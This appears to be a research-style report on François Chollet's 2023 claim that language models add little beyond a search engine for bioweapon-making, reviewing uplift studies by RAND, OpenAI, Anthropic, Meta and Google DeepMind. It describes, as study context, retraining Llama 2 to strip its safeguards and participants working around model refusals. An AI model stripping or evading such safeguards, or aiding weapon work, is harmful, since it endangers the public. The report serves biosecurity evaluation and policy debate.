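# François Chollet's 2023 claim that language models add little beyond a search engine for making bioweapons

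## Chollet's claim and the 2023 dispute over open-weight models

In 2023 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, argued on the social network X that a large language model gives someone trying to make biological weapons little that a Google search does not. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text how to continue any text it receives. Chollet made the remark during a dispute over whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models, in which biological weapons came up repeatedly. The exact wording and date of the post are unconfirmed. The programmer Simon Willison's blog quotes remarks by Chollet from 2018 to 2025, but none concerns bioweapons. This report therefore paraphrases the claim and infers its reasoning from other things Chollet wrote that autumn.

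Chollet was best known for Keras, a free software library that made neural networks much easier to build. The Mindscape podcast introduced him in 2024 as a senior staff engineer at Google, and he has since co-founded the company Ndea and the ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles. On his website, he lists "democratizing" AI among his main interests. The same page describes a question-answering service he built in 2014, nine years before his claim about bioweapons. The service ran a Google search for each question and passed snippets of the results to a small language model, which composed the reply.

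### What was at stake in autumn 2023

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of "open-weight" language models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, identifies the two properties that worried people: a developer cannot recall the weights after release, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further. In November 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 38* that once a model is out, "your safety protocols will be removed."

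On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and on 1 and 2 November Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" in a speech that week. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that officials and companies repeatedly cited such weapons as a reason for caution about open release. The article also described a precedent, Senator Dianne Feinstein's attempt nearly thirty years earlier to outlaw the publication of bomb recipes on the internet.

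The executive order was mild. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. No company had yet reached that level, according to one commentator included in Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023). In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani noted that the order did not require licensing and judged it good news on paper for open models.

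Other proposals went further. Filan (2023) interviewed Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, for a podcast. She had just led a long report on the risks and benefits of sharing models, which argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, warned that such proposals would leave the most powerful technology in the world in the hands of a few companies, which could then shape what people believe and how they act. That concentration of power might be justified if LLMs brought mass-casualty weapons within reach of many more people, but biological risk clearly could not justify it if LLMs added nothing to what Google already offered.

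### The reasoning behind the claim

On 3 October 2023, Chollet posted on X that an LLM is a repository of millions of "vector programs" mined from human-generated data. The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program* reproduced the post. On 9 October, he explained the idea at length in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*.

The essay starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google system that assigned each word a vector (a list of numbers) so that words which often occur together lay close together. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result near "queen", although nobody had trained the system to do this. Chollet argued that LLMs do the same thing on a far larger scale. In his account, word2vec had a simple "gender vector", while an LLM holds elaborate transformations, such as one that rewrites a poem in the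 style of Shakespeare. He compared a prompt to a database query, with part of it locating the transformation and the rest supplying the material to transform. He wrote that rewording a prompt until it works is no different from trying other keywords when searching Google for software.

The claim about bioweapons follows easily from this view. If prompting is a kind of lookup and everything in the model comes from existing text, then someone who asks about pathogens gets roughly what a patient searcher would have found.

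The essay does not quite support that step. Chollet wrote that an LLM differs from an ordinary database in two ways. It stores programs as well as facts, and its contents are continuous, so a user can land between two stored points and retrieve "a lot more than you put into it", some of it false or meaningless. A traditional search engine returns documents, and the reader has to combine them. In a February 2024 remark that Willison also quotes, Chollet called LLMs a big curve fit to a very large dataset, tremendously useful for automating a known task that matches the training data but unable to cope with novelty. Someone trying to follow a documented laboratory procedure faces a known task, so Chollet conceded more than it appears.

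Willison (2023), in an entry dated 13 November, quotes Chollet as accepting regulation of reckless deployments and of monopolistic behaviour by LLM providers, but opposing regulation of the technology itself, which he said needed it no more than databases or transistors did. He compared capping the size of models to capping the size of databases, and said such a cap would not age well. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, and Jim Fan of Nvidia took a similar position on the executive order, arguing that governments should regulate applications and not the underlying models.

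Mowshowitz's answer to Ng and Fan also applies to Chollet. If the weights are public, somebody will do whatever can be done with the model after modifying it, and forbidding particular applications will not stop them. The database comparison withstands this objection only if the model, like a database of public facts, contributes nothing dangerous of its own. Chollet's position on regulation therefore depends on his claim about bioweapons, or something like it, being true.

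The remark can mean at least three things:

1. The language models of 2023 added little to a web search for someone seeking a biological weapon.
2. Language models as a kind cannot add much, because they retrieve what people have already written.
3. Biological risk therefore gives no reason to restrict open-weight models.

These claims need different evidence. An experiment on the models of 2023 could confirm that those models were useless to a bioweapon maker, but it would not test later models. The claim about language models in general is a prediction, and a single later model that clearly outperformed a search engine would refute it. The policy conclusion is harder to test because it also depends on the value of open release and on how well other barriers hold.

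Others shared Chollet's view. Transformer's 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says early scepticism about AI and biological weapons rested on the same idea, that LLMs could not give bad actors knowledge they couldn't already find with a search engine.

### Measuring what a model adds

Chollet's claim compares language models with a search engine. Researchers express such comparisons as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. They may report uplift as a difference or a ratio, but either way it depends on what the people without the model are allowed to use.

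In a hypothetical experiment, three groups of volunteers take the same harmless biology test, marked out of 100. The group relying on memory averages 10, the group with web access averages 40, and the group with both the web and an LLM averages 44. The LLM group's uplift is 34 points (a factor of 4.4) over memory alone and 4 points (a factor of 1.1) over web access. A sceptic and an alarmed official could each quote a correct figure from this experiment, but only the smaller one bears on Chollet's claim, because he compared LLMs with a search engine.

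Ratios can also mislead when scores are low, because a rise from 1 to 3 triples the score but still leaves nearly everyone failing.

The broader concept is marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines and textbooks, already allow. Uplift on a test is evidence about marginal risk but does not prove it, since answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon.

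### The case for concern

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued the opposite before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He testified that some steps in producing a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks and that takes specialised expertise, which helps keep the public safe. He said the AI tools of the day could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the systems he expected within two or three years and saw a substantial risk that they would supply the missing pieces.

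Despite their dispute, Amodei and Chollet both thought the models of 2023 gave poor help with making bioweapons. They disagreed over whether any of that help went beyond what a search engine could provide, and much more over what later models would be able to do. Amodei's evidence came from Anthropic's work with biosecurity specialists, which the company had not published in detail, so outsiders could check little of it. Still, his testimony points to a weakness in the retrieval argument. Knowledge that no single web page contains can be pieced together from many specialist papers, and a system that interpolates between texts might be able to do this.

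Three months later, Gopal and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt at a public demonstration in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They organised a hackathon at which participants pretended to be seeking a historical pandemic virus. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one that the researchers had cheaply retrained to remove them. The safeguarded version mostly refused, but the retrained one answered, and some participants obtained nearly all the key information the researchers were looking for.

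The study is good evidence that Meta's safeguards did not hold once the weights were released. It had no internet-only group, so it could not measure whether the model helped participants more than a search engine would have.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper, one critic complained that the model could provide harmful information only to a user expert enough to know the answer already. He called it an "inefficient, expensive, hallucinatory" route to what Google and textbooks offer free, and thought it odd to base a proposal about legal liability on such a result. A co-author replied that the paper's central claim had never been that current models such as Llama 2 were better than search engines or print. The co-author did think this likely, given how helpful the models were for planning and judging feasibility, but was concerned about future models, which might guide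 an unskilled person through a process that the person did not understand.

Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Public Weights?*, made a related complaint. Kaufman worked with some of the paper's authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and liked much of the paper, but he found its main claim unclear. It could be that publishing weights lets people remove safeguards, which will matter once models are good enough, or that a model without safeguards could already teach people to obtain a pandemic virus. Showing that the safeguards can be removed is enough to support the first claim, but the second requires a comparison with other sources of the same information.

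The authors' reply is fair, since their title does say "future", but it concedes most of Chollet's claim about the models of 2023. Their forecast about later models was not unreasonable. GPT-4, OpenAI's closed model, was already much stronger than Llama 2, and open models had been improving quickly. The case for taking the forecast seriously is somewhat stronger because open release is irreversible, so proof of danger would come too late if it came after the weights were public. But that is an argument for testing each model before its release, with a proper comparison group, and it does little to show that releasing Llama 2 was a mistake. RAND, a research institute, was already preparing a controlled study with an internet-only group, and both RAND and OpenAI reported results early in 2024.

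### Information or laboratory skill

Many sceptics thought the comparison with Google was irrelevant because they doubted that information was the obstacle. Katie Link of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote in response to the executive order that the know-how is available online and that the hardest part is the laboratory work, which remains "really difficult, expensive, slow, and unpredictable." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, likewise argued that instructions alone do not give anyone a weapon.

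Scholars were making a version of this argument before the chatbots appeared. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, studied the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African weapons programmes and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She stressed tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey and that people learn by doing, usually beside someone who already has it. Programmes with money, staff and documents still struggled when they lacked this knowledge or when their organisation kept apart the people who had it.

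*Propaganda or Science*, an essay on open models and bioterrorism, illustrates the point with a hypothetical case in which lack of knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of building an effective weapon. Some other obstacle, such as getting synthetic DNA or growing large quantities of material, makes up the other 99.9%. In that case, an LLM can remove at most 0.1% of the difficulty, so biological risk is a poor reason to ban open models. The essay draws a comparison with atomic bombs, for which governments control enriched uranium but not physics textbooks.

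The percentages are hypothetical, and the conclusion depends on treating difficulty as a sum. Success might be better modelled as a product, since an attacker needs both the knowledge and the ability to carry it out. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the information right and a one in 1,000 chance of executing it (again, invented numbers), the overall chance is one in 2,000. A model that makes the information certain doubles that to one in 1,000. A sceptic can fairly reply that the chance is still tiny, but whether it is tiny enough depends on how many people try and how many would die. Biology is a bad case because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while a chemical weapon has to be delivered to its victims. In *AI 38*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad on the nerve agent sarin, whose chemistry is public but which kills only about five people a year in terrorist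 attacks because it is hard to deliver to a crowd.

The more direct reply to the skill argument is that information and execution are not so separate. A search engine returns the same pages whatever has gone wrong in the user's experiment. A model can take a description of a failed step, suggest likely causes, ask what the user saw and adjust its advice, which is part of what an experienced colleague does for a beginner. Programming was already a comparable case in 2023, when someone who wanted a small web application could spend hours reading tutorials, or could ask ChatGPT for one and paste back the error messages until it worked. If such coaching carries over to the laboratory, a model would help with execution, the 99.9%, as well as information, the 0.1%.

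A language model's usefulness in programming might carry over badly to laboratory work. Error messages are text, but a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to report, or may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Some manual skills also come only with repetition. Nobody in 2023 had measured how much of a laboratory worker's tacit knowledge a conversation with a model could replace.

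## The first controlled studies, 2024: RAND and OpenAI

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment with an internet-only control group, which the Llama 2 hackathon had lacked. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, supplied some of RAND's participants and judges, and wrote and graded the tasks for OpenAI.

### RAND's planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe a study in which 45 researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. The main comparison was between 12 teams of three. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with LLMs. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet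 and a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random. It did not name the models, so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products.

Each team had seven weeks to write a detailed plan, and each member could work on it for no more than 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The experts met for two days to discuss their disagreements before settling on final scores.

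RAND combined the two scores into a single "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root, since an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 5 on one kind of feasibility and 1 on the other gets 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 on both gets 3. The 12 teams scored as follows.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
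| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 of the four internet-only teams. If LLMs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory. RAND concluded that existing LLMs "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

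Mouton and colleagues calculated that their sample could detect a difference of about one point, and that confirming one as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better. These results could easily have occurred even if the LLM improved the typical plan by half a point. The researchers acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They also concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the LLMs of summer 2023, but 12 scores are too few to establish that. The chat logs support the conclusion better, because the researchers found nothing in them that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the web.

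Differences between teams were another problem. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. RAND also added three teams to the third scenario, all with an LLM. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third consisted of people skilled at bypassing a model's safeguards, and it scored highest of all, at 5.24. Judging by the logs, this team succeeded because it read the academic literature carefully, and the model helped little. Its score is also somewhat inflated, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had an LLM.

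Some participants' comments resembled Chollet's claim. One team using LLM A said that it "just saves time" and offered nothing missing from the literature, and another "defaulted to using Google instead". But LLM A refused many detailed questions, which is partly why its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, though its users had to spend time checking its answers. RAND did not test any retrained model or any without safeguards, so its results provide little evidence about open-weight models.

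### OpenAI's test with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people, each working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people chosen at random had only the internet, and the other 25 also had GPT-4. The students used the standard GPT-4, while the experts used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

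Each participant did five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody would learn a complete method. Participants had up to five hours and typically took about three. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary details) and innovation, without knowing which participants had access to GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

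Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it. Among students the gap was only 0.25. The gaps in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, but OpenAI warned that these might reflect the length of GPT-4's answers, since people searching the web do not always write down everything they find. GPT-4 had no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

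Some of OpenAI's other observations favour Chollet. People with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages, so the model partly replaced a search engine. Dangerous material was also easier to find online than the researchers had expected. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, they suggested that the bottleneck was more likely to be access to laboratories and expertise than information.

The students and experts used different versions of GPT-4, so the results don't establish that it helps experts more than beginners. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent some time trying to get around the safeguards. The difference between 0.88 and 0.25 could come from the experts' knowledge, their lower refusal rate or both. The study also didn't test beginners using an unrestricted model, the group that most worried opponents of open release.

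### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and also reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. Both can be true, because the first statement describes the size of the gap and the second describes how confident anyone can be that GPT-4 caused it. With 25 people in each condition, one group could easily include a few stronger biologists by chance. The 0.88-point difference might be a real effect, or it might disappear if OpenAI repeated the experiment with other people. The words "at most" are harder to defend, because chance can also hide a benefit, and the true effect could be larger than 0.88 points.

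Whether the results counted as statistically significant also depended on how many comparisons OpenAI corrected for. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons. At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, two or three of them would look significant even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which guards against such false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving a stricter threshold of 0.001 for 50 comparisons. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

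Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this single test was the right one, because the correction makes sense when researchers try many comparisons without a hypothesis, and this study set out to test whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had understated the risk, probably by accident. He added that failing to find an effect in groups of 25 does not show that there is none.

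Marcus is right about total accuracy, which is the natural summary of the experiment. OpenAI wrote that, in tests for dangerous abilities, missing a real risk may do far more harm than a false alarm. Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent as coin tosses are. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

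Marcus also pointed to a task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it. This difference could be due to chance. If GPT-4 had no effect and the five successes fell at random, four or more would land in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also singled out this task after seeing the results, which the correction is meant to guard against.

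For such results, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected figures and using equivalence tests before calling a model safe. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be worrying and then check whether the data rule it out. Such a test would have been difficult in January 2024, because nobody knew how many points on either scale would make a real attack more likely.

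The two studies are also more compatible than they look. Average scores were lower with an LLM in RAND's study and higher in OpenAI's, but RAND's data are consistent with a gain of up to about 0.8 points. That is close to the gain OpenAI measured among experts, though the studies used different scales and can only be compared roughly. OpenAI suggested that its larger sample and unrestricted model, among other design differences, might explain why it saw a gain and RAND did not.

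### What the studies left out

That March, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations might have overstated their conclusions. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan, OpenAI had tested whether they could find information, and nobody in either study had tried to make anything.

He also thought the scores discarded useful information. Under OpenAI's marking scheme, participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so a nearly complete answer could score about the same as a worthless one. The rule is sensible, because a project that fails early goes no further, but the scores don't show who needed only one more hint, and a model might help those people most. Walsh complained that OpenAI had used a single scenario, which seems to be a misunderstanding, since each of its five tasks involved a different agent. His point about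 funding is stronger, because an AI company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, while independent researchers may be unable to get unreleased versions such as the GPT-4 that did not refuse.

The results are hard to interpret because the studies included no laboratory work. A written test overstates a model's help if practical skill is the main obstacle, as Link and LeCun had argued, but understates it if the model is most useful after an experiment has failed. Researchers later began to examine how much models help in the laboratory, in work such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

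Both studies were also short compared with the months a determined attacker might spend, and in that time he could become much better at using the model. Both used models from mid-2023, so neither could show what later systems would be able to do. OpenAI tested the June version of GPT-4, without web browsing or other tools.

### The evidence at the end of 2024

Meta ran a similar test on an open-weight model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, consult hundreds of scientific papers and run code. Meta found no significant uplift and judged that releasing the model carried a low risk. Meta was assessing its own product and the test was short, but it did involve the kind of model that the 2023 dispute had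 been about.

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al.) reviewed the published research and identified four studies of whether LLMs help people plan biological attacks. One was a 2023 classroom exercise with no internet-only group. The other three were RAND's study, OpenAI's study and Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model, for which Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without full details. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), a later comparison of studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, lists Anthropic's test as a trial with 30 experts and no significant uplift. Gryphon Scientific took part in the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies, so they are less independent of one another than they might seem.

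Peppin and colleagues concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk altogether. They urged researchers to study every step towards an attack, because no experiment had linked better access to information to success at the later steps. Some of the authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that publish open-weight models, but most came from universities and research institutes. They accurately described the evidence as weak, but their claim that LLMs do not meaningfully increase the risk relies too much on small studies that could have missed a moderate effect.

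A supporter of Chollet could fairly say that none of these comparisons with the internet had yet shown a clear advantage for LLMs, even with an open-weight model. Peppin and colleagues quote the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which made almost the same claim as Chollet in January 2024, saying that LLMs provided no information beyond what was already on the internet. If his claim was only about the models of 2023, it had held up reasonably well, particularly for people with little training.

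A critic could reply that OpenAI's experts probably had benefited, and that the models were improving. By the end of the year OpenAI had a stronger model, o1, which it said could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It still rated the risk as limited because o1 could not replace laboratory skills. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) described work at Los Alamos National Laboratory on whether GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, the kind of question that RAND and OpenAI had left open in January.

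Some researchers thought the models of 2024 were already dangerous. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three of them, including the open-weight Llama 3.1, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a virus. They argued that safety assessments had put too much weight on tacit knowledge, because a model can put into words much of what a technical project needs. But their evidence came from dialogues with the models, and their study, like the Llama 2 hackathon, had no internet-only group for comparison.

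## Why AI companies changed their assessment in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, tested it on puzzles designed to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Willison (2024) credits Chollet with the report's statement that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

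Chollet kept his 2023 account of ordinary LLMs. He added that with suitable training data they could reach any level of skill at any task, but they still could not cope with novelty. He thought o3 could cope with it, because it recombined what it had stored into a new program for each problem. That undercuts the reasoning behind his bioweapons claim, which treated a model as a lookup system. He still saw limits in o3, which failed some very easy tasks and had trained on some of the public puzzles. The article does not mention biology, and searches found no later statement in which he repeats or withdraws the bioweapons claim.

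Puzzle scores are no evidence about virology. The AI companies changed their assessments because of their own biological tests.

### Anthropic's planning trial

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards once a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measures this help against the tools available in 2023, the year of Chollet's claim (*System Card*, 2025).

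Part of the evidence came from a controlled trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The other two also had a model with its safeguards removed, either Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Consultants at Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet group 42% and the Opus group 63%. Anthropic reported this as uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet and 2.53 times for Opus.

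As a share of the scale, the 38-point gap is far larger than any gap RAND or OpenAI measured in 2024. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on each of the two averages, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with such small groups. Still, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was just below 2.8. The Opus group would have reached 2.8 with an average of 70%, which was well within the margin of error. The trial could have found the risk acceptable or left it uncertain, but it could hardly have shown a significant additional risk by Anthropic's measure, because the internet-only group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4.

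Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. The model scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic takes a score above 0.8 as a sign that a model has crossed the threshold. But it beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have worried the company.

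Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that it had. Most of the company's tests are "rule-out" tests, in which a poor score shows that a model is safely below the threshold but a good score does not show that it is above. Opus 4 scored too well to be ruled out, but its results did not show that it had crossed the threshold. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic said it might loosen the safeguards if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

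Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block certain answers. It aimed them at long, multi-step help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models", and did not try to block single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic therefore agreed with Chollet that language models add little to Google for isolated facts, but it was concerned about guidance through a whole project.

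### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology. It defined this as the point at which a model could give people with only basic training enough help to produce a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments relied on assumptions that are hard to test, and that access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier.

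On 17 July, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product with that classification. But in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model across. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

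The test results were mixed. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, OpenAI's models beat 63%, a score that only about one in five experts with doctorates exceed, but did not beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. When the models had to find errors in laboratory protocols and explain in their own words how to fix them, all scored below the median expert's 42%.

ChatGPT Agent's clearest advantage was in searching. SecureBio gave it ten difficult biology questions whose answers had to be found in one publication or pieced together from several. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison favours ChatGPT Agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, and ten questions is a small sample. Even so, the result fits Amodei's 2023 warning that AI tools could supply knowledge missing from Google. It also counts against Chollet's claim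 that a user would gain little over Google, because an ordinary search would probably fail on these questions, even though answering them is still a form of retrieval.

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already had laboratory experience and judgement. The novices in OpenAI's threshold would benefit less because they would still need practical skills, and the model made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

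Google DeepMind raised an alarm in August and withdrew it in November. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company reported that the model had enough technical knowledge to trigger an early alert, and that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. Its policy defined that level as one at which a model could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The baseline was an actor without generative AI, who could still use search engines. Deep Think had outscored earlier Gemini models on biology tests and often gave experts more detailed answers, but gaps remained.

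By November, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), further analysis had shown that Deep Think was below the critical level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even trigger the alert. Experts tried to get dangerous help from it and compared its answers with what the internet alone offers. They found "minimal uplift", mostly time saved in collecting public information. Outside testers thought the model saved trained users time but was little help to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. These findings, on a model two years newer than Chollet's claim, are close to his position.

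The absence of an alert for Gemini 3 Pro is harder to interpret because Google DeepMind had rewritten its threshold in September. The new version requires uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale", which the company considers a better measure of real-world danger. Gemini 3 Pro was at least as strong as Deep Think and scored higher on a set of laboratory-biology questions.

Google DeepMind's result and Anthropic's may conflict less than they appear to. In a two-day exercise, a model that only saves time will raise scores, because people without it run out of time. Some of the 38-point gap in Anthropic's trial could have arisen this way, and a determined person with months to spare might have closed that part of the gap using a search engine. RAND had given each participant up to 80 hours and found no measurable benefit, but the models it tested were much weaker. A longer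 trial with a 2025 model would show how much of the advantage comes from saving time.

### Troubleshooting as a test of the search comparison

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring help that a search engine cannot easily give. SecureBio developed it to test how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include an image. In the hardest format, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and it gets no credit for a partly correct answer.

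Experts averaged 22.1% on the test. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) explains that they answered questions within their own specialities. Claude went from below that score to comfortably above it within a year, and by May 2025 Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 all exceeded it. On an earlier, 350-question version, where the human average was 40%, every OpenAI model in the comparison did better, including GPT-4o. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a later language model, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no picture, so images do not explain the experts' low scores.

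Web access seems to help little with these questions. ChatGPT Agent is good at finding papers, but it did no better than earlier OpenAI models on the 350-question version. When SecureBio gave it 15 questions from the newer test that o3 usually got wrong, it got them wrong too. If the answers were on an easily found page, an agent built for browsing should have done better.

This is the best evidence from 2025 against Chollet's general claim that language models can add little because they retrieve what people have written. The models' knowledge came from human writing, but they applied it to specific failures better than specialists did. A beginner with a search engine would have to recognise the problem before knowing what to search for.

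The test still makes the task easier than it would be in a laboratory, because someone has already noticed that the experiment went wrong, described it accurately and listed the possible answers. The models did worse than experts on OpenAI's protocol questions, where the models had to write the answers themselves. Anthropic also released Sonnet 3.7 under its ordinary safeguards even though the model had beaten the virologists, so the company did not regard a high score as sufficient evidence of danger.

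### Objections and the companies' replies

Nearly all of this evidence came from written tasks. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, in which an attacker also needs materials, persistence and manual skill. In September 2025, it replied to sceptics that a model can act as an assistant and help in real time when a procedure fails, which a website cannot do. It noted that RAND's earlier study had found no significant difference, and attributed the change since then to better models.

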